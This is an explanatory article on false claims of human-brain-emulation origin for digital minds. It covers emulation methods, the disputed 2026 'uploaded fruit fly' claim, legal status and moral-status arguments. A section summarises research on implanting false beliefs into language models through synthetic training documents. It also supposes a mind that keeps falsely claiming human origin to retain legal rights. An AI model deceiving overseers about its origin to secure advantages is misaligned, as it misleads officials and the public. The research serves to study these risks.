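# False claims of human-emulation origin and the verification of a digital mind's provenance

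## Brain emulations, designed minds and the cases in between

A false claim of human-emulation origin is the assertion that a digital mind is a copy of a human brain when somebody built it another way. In the reverse fraud, an owner could pass off a real copy as ordinary software. Either lie would be useful only if law or custom treated the two sorts of mind differently, for example by giving copied humans rights that other AI systems lack. Checking such a claim means establishing the mind's provenance, or where it came from and who has handled it. "Digital mind" is a loose term for any computer system that thinks or appears to think, whether or not it is conscious. Nobody has yet copied a human brain into a computer, so nobody has committed this fraud, and hardly anyone has written about it.

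Whole brain emulation, popularly called uploading, is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The resulting mind is an emulation, and the human whose brain was scanned is its donor. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for the technique in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after an expert workshop in Oxford. Much of the roadmap rests on the hypothesis that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks, as long as they had a database of its small parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If the hypothesis is right, a company could run an emulation without being able to explain how it thinks.

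### From brain to running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, describes a procedure that destroys the brain it copies. Ideally, the procedure begins with recording the living animal's neural activity for later use. After the animal dies, technicians fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure.

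A human donor's brain would have to be preserved soon after death. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains in the hope of later revival. The respondents estimated how long after cardiac arrest, with prompt cooling, it would become impossible to trace 95% of synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) back to their cells. Most thought the chance of this would reach 50% between three hours and five days after cardiac arrest. Of 21 who answered a question about memory, 17 agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of the brain's connections, which a scan would therefore have to capture. Four respondents said that no indirect measurement could convince them that a preserved brain still held its memories. The group rated emulation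 as the revival method most likely to arrive first, but disagreed about whether it would really revive anyone. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this work are probably more hopeful than most scientists.

A machine then cuts the fixed brain into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one in enough detail to show single synapses. A fruit fly's brain is about the size of a poppy seed, and Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of one, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). For a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the storage needed as 2 to 2.8 zettabytes in their report and 1 to 1.4 in its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.

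Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Correction is slow. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that reconstructing the male fruit fly connectome published in September 2026 took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae.

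Mistakes that remain in a brain map after correction matter for a human emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point to signs of missed connections in the map of a fly larva's brain. They argue that similar omissions in an emulated person could erase or distort memories and look like amnesia. A genuine emulation might therefore fail to remember things its donor knew.

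A wiring map leaves out much of what makes neurons work. Electron microscopy gives little information about the receptors at a synapse or the ion channels that decide how readily a cell fires, so modellers have to supply these properties. They can stain tissue for particular molecules, rely on known relations between a cell's structure and its function, or adjust the values until the model's neurons fire as the recorded neurons did. Adjustment works best with recordings from the same individual that supplied the map, but Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired datasets exceptionally rare. The neuron model itself can be quite crude. In a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More realistic models divide each cell into up to thousands of compartments and need much more computing power.

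The model runs by updating every neuron in small time steps. Halving the step typically doubles the computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale run would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations a second. The model also needs a body, simulated or robotic, to supply sensory input and turn its outgoing signals into movement. Researchers can then compare its behaviour with the original animal's, and its internal activity with recordings they didn't use for tuning.

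### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A games-console emulator lets a modern computer run games written for an old console. It reproduces what the console's processor and memory did, so the original game code runs unaltered, bugs included. A programmer could instead write a new game that looks and plays like the old one. Players might play this remake for hours before noticing that a rare combination of moves didn't trigger a glitch they remembered. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the remake is a simulation because it mimics outward results, while the console program is an emulation because it mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results.

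They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. The system follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The function f determines how the state changes, and g determines what an observer sees. A second system, with functions F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first only if F is the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the second system emulates the first or only simulates it.

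Brains do not fit the strict version well. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so that a tiny initial difference between copy and original grows until they diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy then behaves as the original might have behaved, so an emulation could answer a question differently from its donor and still be an emulation.

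It is harder to decide how much detail to copy. A console emulator leaves out the electronics of the chips and reproduces only what they did to stored information. Nobody knows where the equivalent cut-off lies in a brain. The 2008 roadmap considered eleven levels of detail, from one equation for a whole population of neurons down to tracking individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose minimum requirements, though a model could meet them and still be a poor copy of the brain. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, represent different cell types, use at least simple spiking neurons and run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

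These definitions concern how a system works, but provenance also depends on the system's history. An emulation descends from a scan of one particular brain.

### What the other kinds of digital mind copy

A designed mind is an AI system that people build and train without copying any particular brain. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a familiar example, if it has a mind at all. It learns to imitate human behaviour from text by a vast number of writers, but it does not copy the neural structure or activity of any of them. It can still produce a fluent account of a childhood because its training text includes many such accounts.

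A data-trained imitation is a designed mind trained on one person's words, recordings or brain data so that it behaves like that person. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it could not. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, thinks models may one day imitate a person's memories and personality closely enough to serve as a "digital descendant". Such a model would be a descendant only in a loose sense, since nothing in it need come from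 a scan of the person's neurons.

Training an AI model on brain data copies the brain's activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that Stanford University announced a large project of this kind on 2 November 2026. It aims to train a model on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people. The project's own page, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), describes volunteers who watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and say what they experienced while scanners record them. These scanners are non-invasive, so they cannot pick out single neurons. Because the plan pools data from many people, the model would not imitate any one of them. The same method applied to one volunteer would produce a data-trained imitation of that person. Its maker could truthfully say that it came from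 a human brain, though it would contain no copy of that brain's wiring.

A distilled mind is a new network trained on the outputs or internal activity of an existing emulation, without copying its structure. This category is an extrapolation from current AI practice. Developers routinely use distillation to train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", and nothing obvious would stop them from using an emulation as the teacher. Suppose a firm runs an emulated tax accountant that is expensive to operate, so it records several million of the emulation's answers and trains a cheaper network to give the same ones. The new network copies the emulation's behaviour, and also its activity if the firm trained it on the emulation's internal states as well. A causal chain runs from the accountant's brain to the student, but the student inherits none of the brain's structure.

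A hybrid combines copied structure with trained or invented parts. Small hybrids based on flies already exist. Linssen and Koene describe networks that take their wiring from a real brain and are then fitted until they can perform computational tasks. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that early studies that combine known circuits with supervised learning show some promise for working out what individual neurons do. Such a model takes its structure from an animal but gets at least some of its working properties from training.

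The line between hybrids and emulations is blurred, because modellers must infer any properties of a brain that they cannot measure. The more values they estimate, the closer an emulation comes to being a hybrid. The same difficulty would arise if engineers used a trained network to fill in a damaged region of a scan. Lawmakers who attached rights to emulations would have to decide how much of the donor's brain a system must reproduce to qualify.

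### Emulation and the law in late 2026

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. There are around ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Before the adult fruit fly, only worms, sea squirts and comb jellies had complete connectomes, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*. The fly's was published in stages, starting in October 2024 with the FlyWire consortium's map of a female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of the brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) of a single adult. The September 2026 map of a male also covers both, and with 166,700 neurons it is the largest whole-brain connectome so far.

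Maps of vertebrate brains are less complete. By 2025 researchers had imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still proofreading the reconstructions. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues record is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The human counterpart is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain with 86 billion neurons, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its cells. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect a complete mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. AI already does much of the tracing, so such estimates could shorten quickly.

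Whole-brain models built on the fly maps have correctly predicted how neurons respond in the circuits for feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected such a model to a simulated body, which walks and grooms itself. Neuroscientists dispute whether that amounts to an uploaded fly. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that the model cannot form memories. The fly maps are public, and *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that by September programmers had put models based on them into Minecraft, Doom and trading bots. It says that this is not mind uploading.

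The worm's wiring has been available since 1986, and simulations now reproduce some of its basic behaviour, but Davy Deng, who works on the problem at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that attempts to emulate its brain activity have failed. Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone is not enough, and wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal in motion. The fly results show that wiring can account for a good deal of behaviour, but they do not refute Deng, because reproducing a few behaviours is much easier than reproducing a brain's activity.

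No emulation of a human or mouse brain exists. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human one as inevitable and probably a few decades away. Others are less sure, including Alan Jasanoff of MIT, who told the McGovern Institute that, on present knowledge, it is hard to imagine how anyone could transfer a consciousness to a machine.

No legal system now recognises a digital mind as a person, whether it came from a brain or from a training run. Linssen and Koene assume for the sake of argument that emulation is feasible, and hold that an emulated individual would be a person like anyone else, with a potential claim to human rights. They also call for legal and ethical standards on the fidelity of emulations, including a minimum set of tests. Legislatures can create new kinds of legal person, as they did with companies, and could grant personhood to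 emulations alone, to all digital minds or to none. Only a law that treated emulations differently from other digital minds would give anyone a legal motive to lie about which kind a mind was.

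## What a claim of human origin asserts and how it can be false

Suppose such a law exists, and a consulting firm runs a digital mind that says it is a dead engineer. The engineer designed bridges and, before she died at 61, signed a contract with a company that preserves and scans brains. The mind discusses her bridges in detail, jokes the way she did and asks after her younger brother. When a client asks what it is, it answers, "I am an upload."

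### Four claims in one answer

That answer combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence. The origin claim is that the mind descends causally from a scan of a human brain. The identity claim is that the donor was a particular named person, here the engineer. The fidelity claim is that the process copied enough of the donor's brain. The authority claim is that the donor, or someone entitled to decide for the donor, permitted this copy.

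The claim about identity can be false while the other claims are true. The firm might be running a faithful emulation of someone who agreed to everything, but that person was the engineer's business partner, not the engineer. He worked beside her for thirty years, so his emulation can imitate her well enough to claim her patents.

Only the fidelity claim is false if the company scans the right brain, with permission, but copies it badly. For example, some of the tissue might have decayed, and technicians might have filled the gaps with average values. The emulation could then be recognisably human but not recognisable as the person scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom treat these as separate levels of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. An "individual" emulation must also behave more like the original brain than like any other,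 and keep most of that person's memories and skills. They list a further level, at which the emulation is the same person living on, but set it aside as a philosophical problem. The identity claim concerns only whose brain the company scanned, so a court could settle it without deciding whether anybody survives the process.

How much copying is enough depends on what the copy is for. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, requires an emulation to recreate the original's internal dynamics, as Sandberg and Bostrom do. The emulation must be detailed enough to reproduce all the relevant behaviours, which in a brain are the cognitive processes. Under this definition, the builder's goal determines which functions must be faithful and which parts can be replaced with something else. A firm that wants bridge designs might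 accept a copy that lacked the engineer's childhood memories, but her brother would not. Some philosophers may ask for more than any software could give. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026) argues that a simulation, unlike a duplicate, shares only a mathematical structure with the brain. Anyone who thinks a person requires more than that structure could accept the other three claims and still deny that the company had copied enough.

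Authority depends on what the donor agreed to. If the engineer permitted one copy, to live with her family, and the company made 200 more and rented them out, every extra copy would have the same origin, donor and fidelity as the first. An investigator could examine one of them for years without learning that it was unauthorised, because the terms of her permission are in her contract.

The origin claim is the hardest to falsify on its own, because if a mind has no donor, any claim about who the donor was is also false. In the nearest case, a company scans the engineer's brain well, with her consent, and then finds the emulation too expensive to run. It stores the scan and sells a network trained on her letters and recorded lectures. The company can show customers a valid consent form and a complete scan of the right brain. Only the link between the scan and the running mind is missing, and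 the genuine documents make people less likely to check for it.

### Lies, exaggerations and honest errors

Proving that a claim is false does not show that anyone meant to deceive. A company that sells the trained network as an emulation is lying, because it knows what it built. A company with a real emulation is exaggerating if it advertises a "complete" copy while knowing that a tenth of it is guesswork. If its scanner missed a tenth of the connections and nobody there noticed, the same advertisement is an honest error, though it misinforms the customer just as much.

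A claim can also start as an exaggeration and become an honest error when people who believe it repeat it. The best-documented example so far concerns a fruit fly.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

Eon Systems, the company behind the walking fly model, hopes eventually to upload people. In early March 2026 its cofounder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly crossing sand towards slices of banana and stopping to groom itself, beside flickering points of light in the shape of a fly's brain. In the accompanying text, part of which Human Progress reprinted, he described several behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". On 8 March the company's chief executive went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling the model "a real uploaded animal" and crediting it with "91% behavior accuracy", a figure he did not explain. In the same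 thread he said that nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the team could not trace its motor neurons, and that the model could not form long-term memories.

Two days later Eon Systems described the parts in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). All of them came from published research. The brain was a leaky integrate-and-fire model wired according to the FlyWire connectome. A separate model covered the part of the visual system that detects motion. The body, called NeuroMechFly, had 87 joints and took its shape from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

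Software ran these parts in a loop, exchanging signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model calculated how their activity spread. The software then read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converted it into simple instructions such as "go forward" or "turn left". The body moved, which changed what the fly sensed in the next cycle.

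The connectome selected behaviours. For example, virtual dust activated touch neurons on the antennae, whose signals passed through the brain model to neurons that trigger grooming. Controllers in the body model, not the connectome, moved the legs, and they had learned beforehand to imitate the movements of real flies. The team used only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and manually set how strongly each affected movement, such as the speed of a turn. Eon compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. Eon also called the visual model's activity "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did. According to Carboncopies Foundation, the display lighting up on the right of the video showed this activity.

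The foundation objected that a body already able to walk and groom can hide flaws in the brain attached to it. Even a random signal might produce what looks like fly behaviour. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston similarly argued in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced with a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk forward).

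The evidence supports them. NeuroMechFly's developers had already filmed their virtual fly doing a similar task without a connectome. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that another team had made a virtual fly body walk using a worm's connectome. These results don't show that Eon's connectome had no effect. The brain model Eon used had correctly predicted the responses of real neurons in feeding and grooming circuits, so its choices may well have resembled a fly's, but the video could not show whether they did.

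Andregg defended the claim, telling The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that he did not think of uploading as "a binary concept" and that it had different levels. On that view the fly would be a partial upload. Zeleznikow-Johnston answered that the brain model must then have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as must every other model that uses real wiring data. He argued that saying you have uploaded a fly means that the thing in the computer is in some sense that fly, just as an uploaded photo is still the photo. The comparison doesn't quite settle the matter, because websites compress uploaded photos and hardly anyone objects to losing a little detail. Andregg was right that fidelity comes in degrees, but his headline didn't specify a degree, and most readers would have assumed a high one.

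Published standards did not settle it either. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, co-authored the 2025 survey in which Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for an emulation. Eon's brain model meets several of them, since it includes nearly all the neurons, follows a real connectome and uses spiking cells. Its treatment of cell types is crude, because it separates neurons that excite others from neurons that inhibit them but gives them all the same electrical settings (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). It does worse still on the survey's scales for learning and chemical signalling, because its connections never change and it largely leaves out hormones and similar influences. Carboncopies also wants the model's neurons to fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, and asks whether the model carries the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. If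 it doesn't, the foundation calls it "a generic model, not an upload". Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". He and Andregg preferred different words for the model even though both knew exactly what was in it.

The identity claim was weaker. The Verge noted that the virtual fly combined data from several animals, which made it unclear which fly had been uploaded. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating an individual animal is that someone who knew the original should be able to recognise it in the emulation, and Eon reported no such test.

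Meanwhile the short version had spread. *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said that "this is not a simulation" but warned that the work was unpublished. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, presented the achievement as fact in the headline but as a company's claim in the text. In a thread that Braathen started on the Effective Altruism Forum, the news prompted the suggestion that the fly ought to feel pleasure and pain. An update there, added after Eon published its technical account, was much less confident. These look like honest errors. Eon's own announcement looks more like exaggeration than lying, because the company had built something real, stated some limits at once and listed the parts within two days.

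Calling the fly an upload did not change the legal protection of the fly or of any other program. Critics pointed instead to money and attention. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist, told The Verge that he understood the value of hype for fundraising but did not find the claim of a real uploaded animal credible.

Talk of uploaded flies resumed in September with a set of amateur demonstrations. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one demonstration, a fly appears to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its maker had trained it so heavily on a single song that it could not play others and made little use of what it saw.

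The argument over Eon's fly continued after its parts were disclosed because the two sides disagreed about how much a copy must contain to be called one. If a statute gave rights to "uploads" without defining the term, courts would have to settle the same argument, and a mind's freedom or a firm's property might depend on the outcome.

### When the mind believes its own story

Unlike Eon's fly, the engineer can make claims about herself. She may sincerely claim a human origin and be wrong, if whoever built the mind also gave it her memories.

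Developers can already implant false beliefs in language models. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 false statements, one at a time, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each statement, the researchers described in detail a world in which it was true, then had an AI system write tens of thousands of documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. They trained a language model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

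The models kept many of the beliefs when challenged. When the researchers told a model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, it gave up the belief only slightly more often. In four-turn debates with another AI system that pointed out contradictions, the models often defended their beliefs with supporting details from the invented world. The internal activity associated with these beliefs also resembled that of genuine knowledge. Blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity, were easier to dislodge and left distinguishable traces inside the model. When a model was merely instructed to believe something, it tended to abandon the belief when challenged.

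These were beliefs about the world, so applying the result to a mind's beliefs about its own past is an extrapolation. Still, an ordinary life story contradicts very little. A model has no reason to doubt that a certain girl grew up beside a harbour and became an engineer, but it might doubt that it used to be her, since its training data would include the fact that nobody has ever uploaded a human. That reason for doubt would disappear once real emulations were common.

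Someone who implants such a history to collect the benefits of human origin commits the fraud, and the mind is the instrument and perhaps also a victim. If a games studio gives a character a human past without meaning to deceive anyone, and a later buyer removes the label and registers the character as an emulation, the buyer commits the fraud. A firm that bought the mind in good faith and advertised it as an emulation would be making an honest error, but it would be lying if it continued after seeing good evidence of the truth. The mind would also be lying if it kept claiming human origin after seeing such evidence, though it would have an unusually strong reason to keep quiet if it would lose its legal rights by telling the truth.

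Checking for sincerity would not expose a mind that had been trained to believe, falsely, that it was a human emulation. An official could correctly conclude that the mind was sincere and still register it under a false origin. Correcting the entry would not require finding anyone guilty. An owner might also be able to use the same technique to conceal a human origin, by training a real emulation to believe that it had always been software.

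### Four explanations for the engineer

The mind that says it is the dead engineer might be a real emulation of her, a distilled mind, a data-trained imitation, or a designed mind with an invented past. Any of the four could talk fluently about bridges, so fluency doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose instead her brother asks about the night they sank a borrowed boat, a story neither of them ever wrote down or told in public.

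If the mind is a real emulation, it should remember the boat or say that it can't. It may get details wrong, because people do and because scanning errors could damage a memory. Its internal wiring should match whatever survives of her brain or the images of it. Making the emulation should also have left traces outside the mind, such as preserved tissue, image files and large computing bills.

A distilled mind also requires that somebody scanned the engineer and ran her emulation, which means much of the paperwork could be genuine. What it knows depends on what the emulation did while the firm was recording it. If the emulation spent that time answering questions about load and corrosion, the distilled mind probably knows nothing about the boat and may make up a story. Training on the emulation's internal activity might carry over more, though nobody knows how much. The distilled mind should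 share many of the emulation's habits and odd mistakes, but its wiring would follow its developers' design and would not match her brain.

Because a data-trained imitation learns from the archive, it should be strong on anything in the engineer's letters and lectures, and weak on the boat. It would probably repeat the archive's mistakes too. If a trade magazine once misdated her first bridge, the imitation might confidently give the wrong year. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a small version of this kind of mind, a network trained on recordings of real flies walking and flying, which steers a virtual body without copying any fly's brain. The institute calls the result the most realistic simulation of a fruit fly so far. An imitation of the engineer could likewise seem more lifelike than an early emulation of her.

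A designed mind with an invented past knows the life its maker wrote for it. If the engineer it claims to be never existed, no university or employer will have a record of her. If the maker used a real dead woman's name, the public facts will be accurate but most of the private ones will be invented, with the most detail where the maker expected questions. Since no one was scanned to make the mind, any scan records are forged or belong to someone else.

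The predictions can overlap if someone cheats. The brother could have told the maker about the boat in return for a share of the proceeds, and then even an invented past would include it. Ruling out the other three explanations also does not prove that the mind is the engineer. A real emulation of her business partner would also derive from a human brain, and he might have heard about the boat from her.

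## Why human origin might bring rights and who would gain by faking or hiding it

Faking a human origin is useful only if human origin brings some advantage. A legislature might attach rights to it because a mind's origin is evidence of whether it is conscious, because a dead person's property should stay with that person's emulation, or because a company could otherwise manufacture voters. Philosophers have developed the argument about consciousness furthest.

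### Origin as evidence of consciousness

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that a system's history bears on whether we should think it conscious, even when its behaviour is as sophisticated as ours. They begin with the harmless gopher snake, which sounds like a rattlesnake when it shakes its tail in dry brush. The rattlesnake is the model, the gopher snake is the mimic, and the predator that hears them is the receiver. The model's rattle (S1) normally indicates venom (F). The mimic has a similar feature (S2) because receivers treat S1 as a sign of F, so S2 is poor evidence that the mimic has F.

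The argument then runs:

1. In cases of mimicry, S2 is not normally enough to show that the mimic has F.
2. Many AI systems are consciousness mimics. They show features that suggest consciousness, modelled on human features, for an audience that takes those features in humans as signs of consciousness.
3. So we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from behaviour that would normally indicate consciousness in a human.

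The second premise depends on how developers train language models. In the first and largest stage of training, they reward only resemblance to human text. If the text had been different, the model's answers would have been different too, even if the world had been the same. Later stages complicate this, because developers also reward correct answers and success at tasks. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that their argument would not apply to a system trained mainly by interacting with the world directly.

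Basing a law about human origin on this argument requires some extrapolation. An emulation of the dead engineer would greet her brother warmly because technicians had copied the circuits that made her do so. Nobody would have chosen those circuits for their effect on him, so the warmth would not be mimicry. If rights should go to minds we have good reason to think conscious, and behaviour is better evidence of consciousness in emulations than in mimics, an official could reasonably treat two minds differently even if they behaved alike.

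That reasoning assumes that consciousness survives the move into a computer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, but anyone who thinks consciousness needs more than the right computation will disagree. Emulations may not be free of mimicry either. Modellers have to guess the properties that a scan misses, and a company that adjusted its guesses until the person's family was satisfied would be shaping the mind to convince them.

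Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument gives grounds for doubting that a mimic is conscious, but the mimic may still have F. A demanding audience can even force it to acquire F, since the obvious way to behave for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They argue that a system's history affects what we are justified in believing about its consciousness, and they take no position on whether history affects consciousness itself. Their argument therefore doesn't justify a statute that makes origin the conclusive test.

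*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) defends the opposite view. It argues that if a mimic does as well as a human in every kind of interaction, anyone who treats the mimic differently must be relying on something outside the interaction, namely metaphysical commitments. The different treatment does have to rest on something outside the interaction, but that can be ordinary evidence. For example, someone who finds a motionless snake in a toy-shop bag has good reason to think it is rubber because of where they found it.

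If a mind's history is evidence that it is conscious, however, then forging that history fabricates evidence of consciousness. An imitation of the engineer sold as her emulation would be a mimic in the strict sense, with her brother as the receiver. A false scan record would remove his main reason to doubt it.

### Property, contracts and debts

If the law treats an emulation as the same person as its donor, the emulation keeps the donor's property and contracts. A designed mind that merely resembles the donor is somebody else and has no such claim. A court deciding who owns the engineer's patents therefore needs to know whether the mind in front of it came from her brain.

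Muzyka (2013) argues in *The Right to be Uploaded* that if the emulation is the same person as the donor, there is nothing to inherit, because the owner is still around. The emulation would keep the donor's fortune and debts and carry on with the donor's duties. Muzyka thinks many chief executives and scientists would welcome this.

This is a good argument for checking origin, but it applies only to claims to one person's estate. It gives no reason to let anyone delete or mistreat a designed mind. Human law already separates inheritance from protection against harm. A child with nothing to inherit has the same right not to be assaulted as a child with rich parents. Human origin also wouldn't be enough to win the patents. The emulation of the engineer's business partner has a human origin but no claim to them, and 200 copies of the engineer would all have the same claim.

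### Manufactured voters

Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that software can be copied exactly and quickly, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime. A party that lost an election by 20,000 votes could create enough new supporters to win the next one.

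Lawmakers might respond by giving the vote only to minds of human origin. That alone would not work, because a company can copy an emulation as easily as any other program. They would also have to allow only one vote per donor, however many copies were running. One vote per design would be a much weaker limit, since a developer could easily make a million slightly different designs. Genuine donors are scarce because each one is a human being whose brain somebody scanned. That scarcity makes origin useful for limiting the electorate, but it also gives a political party a reason to invent donors.

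### The ontogeny principle

The main objection to ranking minds by origin is the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward and Bostrom and Shulman restate. It holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in their ontogeny, or how they came into existence. If a mind made from a scan and one made by a training run met those conditions, they and their interests would matter equally for their own sake.

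This principle and the mimicry argument are compatible. The principle applies to beings that have the same conscious experience, whereas the mimicry argument is about what to believe when nobody knows whether they do. Someone who accepted both would use origin as a clue to consciousness until a better test existed, and would stop using it against any designed mind that other evidence showed to be conscious. A law that still denied such a mind rights because of its origin would violate the principle, which is one reason to consider dropping the origin test.

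Bostrom and Shulman mention two theories that might allow exceptions, though designed minds could benefit from both. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for pets and human babies. An emulation might therefore gain status from a family that welcomed it, but so might a designed mind that the same family loved. Shelly Kagan, also a philosopher, holds that a human with severe cognitive disabilities has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical abilities. By extension, a badly scanned emulation might keep a human's status because a slightly better scan would have produced a complete person. But a faulty designed mind might be just as close to a complete one, if its developers needed to change only one training setting.

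Equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. Parents may favour their own children without thinking that other children matter less. Bostrom and Shulman add that overriding practical reasons could justify a law that discriminates between minds of equal status. In their example, the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass-replication, but not that of similar minds with a different history. The aim would be to reduce the incentive to make such copies and the harm they could do.

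This exception deals with the voting problem without favouring human origin, because it depends on whether the copying was legal. It would restrict 10,000 illegal copies of the engineer just as it would 10,000 illegal copies of a chatbot. Bostrom and Shulman offer all their propositions tentatively and accept that non-discrimination principles may need limits for a society to agree on them.

### What a false claimant could win

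The value of a false claim depends on the legal status of genuine uploads. Muzyka describes a range of possible statuses, from property to full personhood. The last column extends his proposals to a mind with no donor.

| Legal status | What a genuine upload would receive | What a false claimant would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No rights of its own | Nothing, though its seller could charge more |
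| Human remains | Protection from defacement, as for a body | Protection from tampering, and a market among grieving families |
| Some rights without personhood | A ban on harmful alteration, and rules on when an owner may dispose of it | Some safety from deletion, though it would still have an owner |
| Same person as the donor | The donor's rights, fortune and debts | A whole estate, but only once per donor |
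| Ward of a living donor | Supervision for three to five years, then separate adulthood | Little, because the donor can deny the claim |
| Grown-up descendant | Immediate personhood and the donor's surname, but no share in the donor's copyrights or board seats | Personhood for every copy, with no estate to dispute |

Someone trying to claim a single donor's fortune would want the law to treat uploads as the same people as their donors. They would then have to deceive relatives and creditors, who knew the donor and have money at stake. The "descendant" rule would better suit someone who wants a thousand minds recognized as legal persons, because those minds would have no claim on anyone's estate and relatives would have no financial reason to object.

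Muzyka considers it fairly plausible that uploads would get limited rights without personhood, because lawyers tend to associate being human with having a body and human parents. An upload would then still have an owner, but the owner would owe it duties that no one would owe a designed mind.

### State laws against AI personhood

At least nine American states have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That count includes North Dakota, but legislators there removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill before passing it, leaving only a general definition of "person" (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026).

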